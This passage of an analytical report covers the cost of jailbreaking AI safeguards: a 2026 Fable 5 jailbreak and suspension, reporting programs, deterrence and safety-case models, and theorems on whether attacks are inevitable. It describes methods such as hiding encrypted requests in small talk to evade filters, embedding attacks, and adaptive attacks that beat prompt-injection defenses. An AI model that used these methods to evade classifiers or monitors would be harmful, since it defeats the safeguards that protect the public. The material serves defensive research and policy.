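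Amazon researchers soon found a narrower method. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed their report at Anthropic's request, wrote that the method amounted to asking the model to fix some code (Fortune, 2026). Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* cites an unnamed source who said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among those who raised concerns with senior officials. In Congress, a Commerce Department official, whom S&P Global identifies as Kessler, declined to confirm or deny a newspaper report about Jassy.

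Accounts of the next day differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said that the government spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to withdraw the model, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. It couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

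The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The model had been available for three days and then unavailable for about 19. Some US organizations had regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much the jailbreak helped attackers. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the government believed the jailbreak gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic disputed this, citing its tests on weaker models, and said the flaws shown in the demonstration were minor and already known. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* relays a Semafor report that officials also suspected a China-linked group of using the method. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and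 Anthropic said they had never raised the suspicion with the company. If Anthropic's tests are right and the suspicion was unfounded, the suspension kept very little from attackers.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. This figure covers only that technique, not variations on it, other narrow jailbreaks or a universal one, and it doesn't measure how long someone would need to find a replacement. Even a 1% success rate would let an attacker through once in 100 attempts on average, although Anthropic says the answers in those cases aren't detailed enough to help with a cyberattack.

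When the classifier stops a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had cited Opus 4.8 as one of the weaker models that could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit code. Someone using Amazon's technique might still get much the same help, unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stopped them. The 99% figure shows that Anthropic could quickly close off a specific route to Fable 5, but it gives almost no indication of how much harder cyberattacks became.

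The new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests from ordinary users. The biology safeguards had been too broad as well. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in the company's tests. A developer that responds to every reported jailbreak by blocking more requests will eventually have to remove some of those blocks or lose customers.

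Anthropic said that if regulators required every company to withdraw a model over any narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. Its draft severity scale is meant to help companies and governments make such decisions better. A jailbreak can score higher if the developer has no quick way to fix it, so the score partly reflects how long an attacker could keep using it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

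### Getting reports to developers

A developer can't fix a jailbreak it hasn't heard about. In the yearly-cost example, suppose the developer takes 60 days to read each jailbreak report and still needs ten days for a fix. Each jailbreak then lasts 70 days, and the attacker's yearly discovery cost falls from $511,000 to $73,000.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have proposed adapting the reporting system for software flaws to cover ways around AI safeguards. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* examines how far cybersecurity methods can help. Professional Security describes the two bodies' suggested principles for bounty programs, which pay for reports of ways around safeguards, and disclosure programs, which accept them. The principles draw on the NCSC's guide to reporting software flaws and on AISI's experience of testing AI models and judging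 a public red-teaming contest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies hope such programs will help keep safeguards effective after a model's release.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current channels for reporting jailbreaks often fail. They say that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws or have no such program. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google directs people to its in-product feedback forms, which have no place to explain how a jailbreak works and no way to track a report.

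Google has said that fixing these problems takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support Barton-Cooper and Gleave on known jailbreak strategies, but Anthropic estimates that fundamental weaknesses take weeks to months to fix, which supports Google in the hardest cases. Even in those cases, a developer is better off learning of the problem early.

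Legal risk may discourage researchers from reporting jailbreaks and companies from recording the reports. Looking for harmful answers violates the companies' rules, so a researcher who reports one may be admitting to a breach. A company that records the report may be creating evidence that a victim could later use in court. When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a nondisclosure agreement with one company may also prevent the researcher from warning the others. That company can then fix its own model while the jailbreak still works on the rest.

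Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 avoids some of these problems. Anyone can submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding on a date agreed with Anthropic. But the program pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed independent grading body to also act as a clearinghouse, alerting all affected companies at once and giving them a limited time to fix the flaw before the researcher could publish. It would also publish how long each fix took, so that *L* could be measured instead of guessed.

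### When the provider keeps no logs

Monitoring conflicts with privacy. A hospital or law firm may want an AI provider to delete its conversations immediately. Real-time classifiers can still screen them, but nobody can reread them later, compare them with conversations from other accounts or use a successful jailbreak to train a better classifier. An attacker using an account without stored conversations risks much less by trying again.

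With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. It acknowledged that this was a real drawback in its dealings with customers. Thirty days is shorter than some of the projects Anthropic worries about. If a novice spreads questions about a weapon over three months and the provider deletes everything after 30 days, no reviewer will see more than a third of that period at once. The provider could keep flagged conversations longer, but that helps only if it flagged the early ones.

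Deleting a customer's logs makes misuse harder to detect, but a provider can partly compensate by offering deletion only to customers whose identity it has checked. The developer of an open-weight model can't use logs or bans against someone who runs the model on their own computer, because that person doesn't need an account and the developer can't see their conversations.

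## When a high cost lowers the risk

Bans, patches and identity checks make a jailbreak more expensive to use. Whether the extra expense prevents any harm depends on what the attacker stands to gain and what else they could do to get it.

### The price of the best alternative

Suppose a rival restaurant would pay up to $500 for the secret mustard recipe, and extracting it from the chatbot costs $300. If the developer raises that cost to $600, the attack is no longer worth making. But if a former cook will sell the recipe for $200, the rival will buy it from the cook whether the chatbot costs $300 or $600 to break, so the stronger safeguard doesn't keep the recipe from the rival.

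An attacker therefore has reason to use a jailbreak only if

$$D + nu < \min(V, A),$$

where *A* is the price of the cheapest other way to reach the same goal and *V*, as before, is what the goal is worth to the attacker. When *A* is higher than *V*, a safeguard that costs more than *V* to break prevents the attack. When *A* is lower than *V*, the attacker reaches the goal anyway and never pays more than *A*. Once the jailbreak costs more than *A*, making it ten times as expensive changes nothing.

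Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. If a model's answer to a harmful question is no better than what the user could find in a library, even a free jailbreak for that question adds almost no risk.

### Whom $14,000 deters

FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is about $14,000. It doesn't include any costs beyond that search, but it is useful for considering how different attackers would respond to the price.

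A high cost would deter nearly anyone who is merely curious. Someone who would give up an evening to see what a chatbot is hiding won't spend $14,000 on it, and probably wouldn't spend $100. The exceptions are hobbyists who enjoy breaking safeguards and so aren't deterred by the hours it takes. Some of the people who attacked Anthropic's 2025 demo before the company offered a prize were probably hobbyists of this kind.

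A criminal seeking profit can compare the price of a jailbreak with the return. Suppose one costs $14,000 and lets an extortion gang attack 30 more companies before the developer fixes it, with an average profit of $1,000 each. The gang gains $30,000, so it will buy the jailbreak. If the developer fixes it after ten attacks, the gang gains only $10,000 and won't buy it. But if the gang can rent ordinary attack software for $5,000 that does the same job, it will attack all 30 companies without the jailbreak.

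A small group that wants to kill many people isn't looking for a profit, so *V* has no useful dollar value. The group's money, time and skill limit what it can do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice attacker as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Someone with $10,000 couldn't afford the search, and someone with $29,000 would have only $15,000 left for equipment and materials. If five people with $29,000 each pooled their money, the search would use only a small part of it, but they would still need someone able to run the search.

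For a state, even a hundred times $14,000 is trivial. A state may also employ weapons scientists and have its own AI models, in which case *A* is low and the jailbreak adds little. But states do find commercial models useful. Timm and colleagues cite cases of states using models in cyberattacks, terrorist groups using them in combat and daily operations, and lone actors using them to plan shootings and bombings. A price of $14,000 could have mattered to the lone actors.

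### One discovery, many users

If 100 users split the $14,000 cost of discovering a jailbreak, each pays $140. If 1,000 users split it, each pays $14. Sharing can attract attackers whom the full cost would deter. A criminal who values the jailbreak at $5,000 wouldn't search for it alone, but three such criminals could split the cost and pay about $4,670 each.

The need for secrecy limits how far the price can fall. Suppose each buyer has a 2% chance of leaking the jailbreak to the developer. With ten buyers, there is an 82% chance that none leaks it, but with 100 buyers the chance is 13%. A cautious seller might stop at ten and would have to charge each buyer $1,400 to recover the cost of discovery.

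If jailbreaks are for sale, a developer can buy them and block them. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might conceivably pay, and retrains its models every 24 hours to block them. The developer needs only one copy of a jailbreak, however many the seller has sold. But the purchase also rewards the seller, who may use the money to look for another jailbreak.

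A published jailbreak can save other attackers money even after the developer fixes it. Timm and colleagues expected that developers had already patched the exact prompts in wide circulation, so they wrote new prompts based on the same ideas. Many of these worked on the two weaker models.

Publication also allows one person to find a jailbreak and another to use it for harm. A hobbyist might spend 50 hours finding a jailbreak for fun and then post it, and a group that could never have found it could use it. The cost of breaking a safeguard therefore has to deter anyone who would share a jailbreak, as well as people who want to do harm. Clymer and colleagues account for this by having the red team continue after release and letting it search the internet and buy jailbreaks with the same resources as a novice.

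### Moving to a less protected model

An attacker who can't break one model can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which the attacker either gives up, attracts the attention of security staff or finds a model weak enough to break. FAR.AI's modeled price for a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons is $102 on Grok 4.5 and more than $14,200 on Claude Fable 5. If the two models were equally useful for the attacker's purpose, the attacker could break Grok 4.5 instead, so Fable 5's safeguards could add at most $102 to the attacker's costs. In biology, none of the four models broke, so switching among them would not have helped the attacker.

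For the same reason, improving the weakest model can do more good than improving the strongest. Raising the cost of breaking Grok from $102 to $5,000 would make this attacker spend another $4,898, while raising Fable 5's to $1 million would add nothing. FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which no widely known or easily discovered jailbreak should reliably get dangerous help from a leading model. The standard requires only defenses that several developers already use, and FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the models they buy to meet it.

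No such standard can protect an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, since they can remove its safeguards cheaply. Even with the safeguards in place, open models tend to be easier to manipulate, according to iAfrica's account of Gray Swan's tracker. But removing the safeguards doesn't make a model more capable, so a strong safeguard on a closed model still matters for tasks that no open model can do yet.

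Anthropic applies this rule to Fable 5's search for software flaws. It aims to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. It considers other flaw-finding low-risk but still blocks much of it as a precaution. If weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, as Anthropic says, then restricting only Fable 5 gave very little protection in that case. A general ranking of models wouldn't have shown this, because a model that is much weaker overall can still match the best one on the specific task an attacker needs.

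How long a safeguard stays useful depends on how quickly open models learn to do the task it blocks. Suppose a closed model learns to find a new kind of software flaw in January and an open model can do the same in October. A strong safeguard on the closed model gives defenders nine months to use the model to find and repair such flaws. The delay is worth less if there is nothing to repair in the meantime, because a patient attacker can wait until October.

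Open models can also make closed ones cheaper to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on one open model and tried them on another, Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The attacks succeeded on 15% of requests within ten attempts. This is far from a universal jailbreak, but attackers can do the expensive part of the search on their own computers, where no provider can ban them.

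### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues propose a way to calculate whether the cost of breaking a safeguard is high enough. Their method is part of a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use (quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer argues that releasing an AI assistant won't raise the expected harm from novices above a chosen threshold.

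Specialists first write a set of requests that cover what a novice would need to ask. Red teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many each person has completed after each hour of work. Closing their accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team sets the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer combines these records into a curve showing how long it takes to evade the safeguards for any number of requests.

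The next part, the uplift model, converts this time into harm. Expected harm per year is

$$R = aH\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *H* is the average damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who works for time *t* succeeds. The developer calculates *R* with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the harm that releasing the assistant would add.

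The red team's results enter through *p*(*t*). If a novice without safeguards in the way would make *r* requests in time *r*/*Q*, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes an extra *E*(*r*), then

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q).$$

In other words, the novice makes the same progress but takes longer, and some novices give up first.

Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack, and they must spend two months evading safeguards for every month of useful work. An attacker who gives up after three months gets only one month of useful work done. The table gives invented chances of success for each kind of attacker.

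| Time before giving up | Attempts a year | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14 | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 5 | 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 1 | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.015 | 0.440 | 0.128 |

The assistant adds 0.425 successes a year without safeguards and 0.113 with them, about a quarter as many. If each success did $1 billion of damage, the safeguarded assistant would add $113 million a year in expected harm, which the developer would compare with its threshold.

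The result also depends on whether most of the attacker's effort goes into finding a jailbreak or using it. Suppose instead that a novice can find a universal jailbreak in one month and then use it freely. The 14 people who give up after a month have no time left to use it, but the others have two or eleven months left for useful work. If their chances of success are 2.5% and 9.5%, the expected number of successes is 0.22 a year, well above the 0.128 in the table. If somebody publishes the jailbreak, the expected number returns to 0.44.

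### The weakest inputs

Red teaming measures only the time needed to evade the safeguards. Estimates of the number of attempts, the attackers' patience and the damage from a success come from surveys of experts, who have few real cases to go on. Small errors in these estimates can change the result substantially. In the example, the one person willing to spend a year accounts for 39% of the expected successes with safeguards. If two of the 20 were that patient and only four would give up after three months, the total would rise by 31%, from 0.128 to 0.168. An expert probably couldn't tell whether there are one or two such people.

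The model also fixes the number of attempts in advance, so safeguards lower the risk only by making people fail or give up, not by discouraging them from starting. It leaves out people who start only because a capable assistant is available, which makes the assistant look safer than it is. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but say that developers can set all of them to overstate the risk. They also warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

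Another assumption is that attackers ask the same questions in the same order as they would without safeguards. A real attacker might skip a blocked question and find the answer in a textbook. The calculation also covers only novices, so the developer has to argue separately that the assistant doesn't significantly help experts or states.

The developer commits to keep testing after release, in case new jailbreaks appear, and to bring a rising risk under control within a month, by restricting access if necessary. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly became public. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because novices needed time to carry out their projects, so a one-month response was fast enough. It would be too slow for an attack that takes two days, and they leave such cases to future work. They also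 say that this kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to do serious harm, as can happen in cybersecurity.

### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

A developer that has just received a jailbreak report needs a quicker way to judge it. The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework gives each jailbreak four scores, each from zero to three. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the first version covers cyber jailbreaks and that the Forum is accepting comments until December 21, 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware.

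| Score | Zero | Three | Matching part of the deterrence condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards | Value compared with the best alternative |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack | Number of goals the jailbreak serves |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack | Use cost |
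| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up | Discovery cost |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The final rating, from low to critical, combines them, but capability gain limits how high or low it can go. For example, jailbreaking a model to flood a website with traffic gains an attacker little, because criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak would get a low rating even if anyone could find and use it. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still do harm, but ordinary security practices should be enough to deal with it.

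The likelihood scores are coarse measures of cost. A jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find and one that costs $14 million could both score zero for ease of discovery, although many more attackers can afford the first. Publication can also change the score suddenly, even though the technique stays the same. The total for a jailbreak with scores of 3, 3, 2 and 0 rises from 8 to 11 out of 12 once it is on a public forum. Anthropic's similar draft scale gives a jailbreak zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, but the score is valid only until someone else finds the jailbreak.

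Measuring gain against existing models can hide harm that several companies cause together. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and someone finds a jailbreak for each on the same day. Each jailbreak could score zero because the other jailbroken model is just as capable, yet attackers now have a capability that neither company meant to give them. Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison with conventional tools would avoid this problem if other AI models don't count as conventional.

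### When one success is enough

Deterring most attackers may seem pointless if a single success could kill thousands of people. But the chance of that single success still depends on how many people try and how capable they are. If successes are independent and the expected number is λ, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda}.$$

In the safety-case example, safeguards reduce the chance of at least one success in a year from 36% to 12%, even though attempts still happen and some can still succeed.

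Which attackers give up matters more than how many do. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack, 90 with a 0.1% chance of success and ten with a 5% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 45%. Deterring all 90 of the weaker attackers lowers it only to 40%, while deterring five of the stronger ones lowers it to 29%. A high price is most likely to deter people with little money, who may also be the least capable. But a novice may need the model's help far more than an expert does, so keeping that help from novices can prevent many of the successes it would have made possible.

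The objection is stronger over longer periods. If the yearly rates in the example stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one success would be 99% without safeguards and 72% with them. Over a decade, a safeguard that only slows attackers isn't enough unless the yearly rate keeps falling. Measures outside the model could provide part of that reduction. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests strengthening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, which would also help against attackers who use an open-weight model or no AI at all.

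## Whether measuring cost answers the inevitability arguments

A safeguard that only slows attackers down still has inputs that defeat it. Some researchers have argued from mathematics, and others from the long record of broken defenses, that this will always be true. Their arguments share a general form:

1. Every safeguard of a certain class has at least one input that defeats it.
2. Attackers can find any such input that exists.
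3. Therefore, no safeguard of that class is reliable.

The theorems are meant to prove that an attack is possible. The inevitability arguments also depend on a second claim, often unstated, that the attack is feasible on a realistic budget. Measurements of cost challenge this second claim. Every cipher has a key that unlocks it, for example, but its users are safe as long as finding the key takes too long. Ehghaghi and colleagues make the same distinction between possible and feasible attacks.

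The effort needed to find an input that defeats a safeguard also depends on the attacker's access to the model. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues attacked a small open model, Llama 2, by changing the numbers into which it converts text rather than the text itself. They got it to start complying with every harmful request in their test set after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes through the model. The common automated search for a string of characters takes thousands of times as much computing. But their method requires a copy of the model, so someone who can only type messages to a commercial chatbot can't use it.

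### Misclassified images in high dimensions

The geometric arguments are about image classifiers. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Its simplest proof assumes that all the images lie on a sphere.

On a globe, the northern hemisphere plus a strip reaching about six degrees south of the equator covers 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, half the surface plus a strip of the same width covers at least 99.6%. If a classifier labels at most half of this sphere "cat", the points with other labels cover at least half, so nearly every "cat" point is within that width of a point with a different label.

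For a random image of a cat, the chance that the classifier mislabels either the image itself or some point within a distance ε of it is at least

$$1 - V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Here *n* is the number of dimensions and *V* measures how tightly cat images cluster. If they are spread evenly over the sphere, *V* is 1, and with *n* = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 the chance is at least 99.6%. If *V* is 100, this minimum falls to 58%. If *V* is 1,000, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no meaningful minimum.

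The result therefore depends on how images are distributed, which nobody knows exactly. Shafahi and colleagues prove similar results for the more realistic case of images whose pixel values range from 0 to 1, but those results also weaken as the images cluster. In an experiment, they compared enlarged pictures of handwritten digits with small color photographs that had almost the same number of dimensions. The photographs were much easier to attack, probably because they are more varied. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured.

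*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains that many other geometric proofs start from the fact that classifiers make some mistakes on ordinary images, then show that most images lie close to a mistake. A few apply even to a classifier that makes no mistakes on ordinary images. Human vision is evidence against the broadest claim, that the images themselves make robustness impossible. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) points out that people seem to classify images robustly with a low error rate.

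The proofs by Shafahi and colleagues also assume that the classifier gives every possible image one of the ordinary labels. A classifier that can answer "don't know" could avoid the result, although an attacker could still alter ordinary images so that it gives that answer. This is often acceptable for a chatbot's safeguard, which can block strange messages instead of letting the chatbot answer them. But it will also block some that are harmless.

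These results are also hard to apply to jailbreaks because they concern small changes to an input. A jailbreaker can rewrite a request completely, which gives them more freedom than the theorems assume. But a jailbreaker can only change text by whole words or characters, and the theorems don't show that a small change to a harmful request will get it past a classifier while keeping its meaning.

Even where the theorems apply, they show only that a misclassified input is nearby, not how to find it. Shafahi and colleagues themselves say that the search could be hard enough to prevent attacks in practice, but for images it wasn't. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple algorithms needing little computation broke image defenses far more effectively than any person could. It also reports that similar algorithms are slow and computationally demanding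 against language models, and that experts working by hand routinely do better. The assumption that attackers can find an attack if one exists was therefore reasonable for images but is less certain for text.

### Behaviors that training makes rare

Refusal training makes harmful answers rare but may not remove the ability to give them. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf, Avnery and colleagues argue that prompts can bring out any behavior a model still has some chance of producing, however small.

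They treat a model as a mixture of two writers, an ill-behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with the rest. On average, each sentence in the prompt that is typical of the ill-behaved writer multiplies the odds that this writer will produce the next sentence by at least $e^\beta$, where β measures how different the two writers are. If α is one in a million and β is 5, each such sentence multiplies the odds by about 148, and after three of them the ill-behaved writer has a 77% chance of writing the next sentence.

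The theorem states that a prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right).$$

The number ε sets how close the model's behavior must come to the ill-behaved writer's. With ε = 0.1 and the same α and β, the formula gives a length of 3.5 sentences. To double that length, the developer would have to reduce α from one in a million to about one in 40 trillion.

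Wolf and colleagues estimated α and β for Meta's Llama models, using behaviors such as being disagreeable. With their estimates, the formula gives one to seven sentences when ε is 0.1. In one experiment, a version of Llama 2 trained with human feedback started to behave badly after about three sentences. A prompt telling it to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

A short prompt can still be hard to find. A 128-bit key, for example, fits into 16 characters, but nobody can find it by guessing. The proof builds the prompt from the ill-behaved writer's sentences, but nobody can separate that writer from a real model. In the experiments, Wolf and colleagues instead used a copy of the model that they had trained to behave badly, and its sentences worked. This shows that finding a prompt can take little effort for ordinary bad behavior in an open model. It doesn't show the same for detailed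 help with a weapon, because an attacker would first need a model that already gives such help.

Any model can be described as a mixture of this kind, but the theorem also assumes the two writers remain clearly different however long the prompt gets. It covers only the next sentence the model writes, whereas a novice building a weapon needs many long, accurate answers. It also requires α to be greater than zero, so it doesn't apply to a model that never learned the dangerous information.

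The paper extends the result to some other protections. If the system generates 100 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the required prompt grows by less than a sentence when β is 5. But the theorem doesn't cover a separate classifier that can block the exchange. Such a classifier might easily recognize a prompt full of sentences typical of an ill-behaved writer.

Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could protect a model in theory, because better training lengthens the prompt needed to misuse it. However, they see signs in their experiments that training with human feedback may also raise β. If training reduced α from one in 100,000 to one in 10 billion but raised β from 1 to 5, then with ε = 0.1 the required prompt would shrink from about 15 sentences to five, making the model easier to misuse by this measure. They leave this possibility as a conjecture.

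The theorem gives a good reason to expect that refusal training alone will raise attack costs slowly, but it gives much less information about a model with strong classifiers around it.

### Filters with less computing than the model

An input classifier is usually much smaller than the model it protects, since otherwise checking a message would take about as much computation as answering it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models an attacker can exploit this difference with very little work. Its theorem directly concerns how much work the attacker must do, unlike the geometric results.

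The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n* and chooses a starting number. The solver has to square that number *t* times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* each time. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do every step in order, so more computers don't help.

Knowing the primes gives the maker a shortcut. With the primes 3 and 11, *n* is 33, and ten squarings modulo *n*, starting from 2, give 16. The maker instead divides $2^{10}$ = 1,024 by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20 and gets a remainder of 4, so the answer is $2^4$ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications, even if the solver needs billions.

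In the attack, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits, which the attacker hides in the wording of an innocent message. For example, a customer of the restaurant might chat about the weather and write "cold" for a 0 and "chilly" for a 1. A model built for this purpose would recover the bits, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request for the mustard recipe and answer it. A filter without enough computing power to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the message from real small talk.

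Suppose the model can do a billion squarings per message and the filter 50 million. The attacker can make a puzzle that takes 500 million to solve, so doubling the filter's capacity to 100 million wouldn't help. In this setting, the defender has to give the filter almost as much computing as the model has, while the attacker needs only a few thousand multiplications to make a puzzle.

But the theorem shows only that some model has this weakness, not that every model does. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be contrived, and a developer has no obvious reason to train a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until somebody exploited them. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million through Ethereum, a platform for automated digital contracts, by using a flaw that people had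 considered theoretical.

A cruder version of the problem already occurs when an attacker hides a request in a cipher or language that the main model can read but the classifier can't. The developer can switch to a more capable classifier, which costs more to run, or train the existing one to block anything it can't read.

The theorem also applies only to filters that can't see inside the model. Anthropic's newest system includes a probe that reads the model's activations. If the model had to decode a hidden request before answering it, the probe might detect the decoded request without repeating the decoding. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters aren't enough and that judgment has to be part of the intelligent system itself. That conclusion is compatible with probes, although their theorem doesn't show that probes work.

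A separate theorem about output filters describes a model whose harmful answers look the same as safe ones, even to a filter with more computing power than the model. But it assumes a harm that neither the model nor the filter can check for. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. Their example of harm that is hard to recognize is a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. The theorem fits such cases better than a weapon recipe, because a capable classifier should usually recognize instructions that a novice can follow. An attacker could still ask for the recipe in code and decode it later, unless the input classifier blocks coded conversations, as Anthropic's does.

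### Whether hard searches can protect the defender

Ball and colleagues use a hard computation to hide the attacker's message. A defender might hope that a hard computation could also keep attackers from finding an input that defeats the safeguard.

For some problems, measuring cost can't answer the inevitability arguments. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, study inputs whose features vary independently, like a row of coin flips, and attackers who change only some of the features. Earlier proofs had shown that a misclassified input exists nearby. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody show how to find one in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Their attack doesn't require access to the classifier's internals.

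Even this result doesn't show that the attack takes little computation, because polynomial-time attacks can differ greatly in how many steps they need. For an input with $n = 1{,}000$ features, an attack that takes $n^2$ steps needs a million, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second, while one that takes $n^6$ steps needs $10^{18}$, or about 32 years at a billion steps per second. The result also doesn't directly apply to jailbreaks, because the words in a sentence don't vary independently.

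*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg et al., 2019) constructs a problem with the opposite result. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find inputs that defeat the classifier, but the classifier is robust against attackers with limited computing power.

Digital signatures show how this is possible. A signature is a long number that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Suppose a camera signs every photograph it takes, and a classifier rejects any photograph without a valid signature. A valid signature also exists for an altered photograph, but if the signature scheme is secure, an attacker without the key would need an impossibly long time to find it. Inputs that defeat the classifier therefore exist, but an attacker can't find any of them in practice. A chatbot can't sort requests this way, because no signature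 distinguishes a customer's harmful message from a harmless one.

These two results show that proving that defeating inputs exist doesn't establish how hard they are to find. The search can be efficient or practically impossible, depending on the problem. Neither result covers ordinary language, so neither sets a minimum or maximum price for a jailbreak.

Schwinn and colleagues (2025) note that finding the worst possible input to a neural network is NP-hard in most practical cases, so no known method is always fast. This protects a defender less than it might seem to, because an attacker needs only an input that works, not the worst one.

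### The record of broken defenses

The inductive argument rests on past results rather than a theorem. Three earlier studies beat 30 of 32 defenses against adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then beat twelve defenses for language models. With 42 of 44 defenses beaten, it is reasonable to expect the next published defense to fail too.

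Nasr and colleagues chose defenses that work in different ways. A range in the table means the result varied with the defense, the attack or what the attacker knew.

| Type of defense | Defenses tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | More than 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
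| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% to more than 90% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | 76% to 100% |

Many of these defenses had looked strong because their inventors tested them on fixed lists of attacks. MetaSecAlign, for example, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on such a list, but an attack adapted to it succeeded 96% of the time. MELON relied partly on attackers not knowing how it checked for an attack. The automated search beat it 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

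The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while for every test at least one participant succeeded. This is further evidence that automated attacks can miss weaknesses that people find. But the human result combines all the participants' attempts, so it doesn't show how long a single expert would take.

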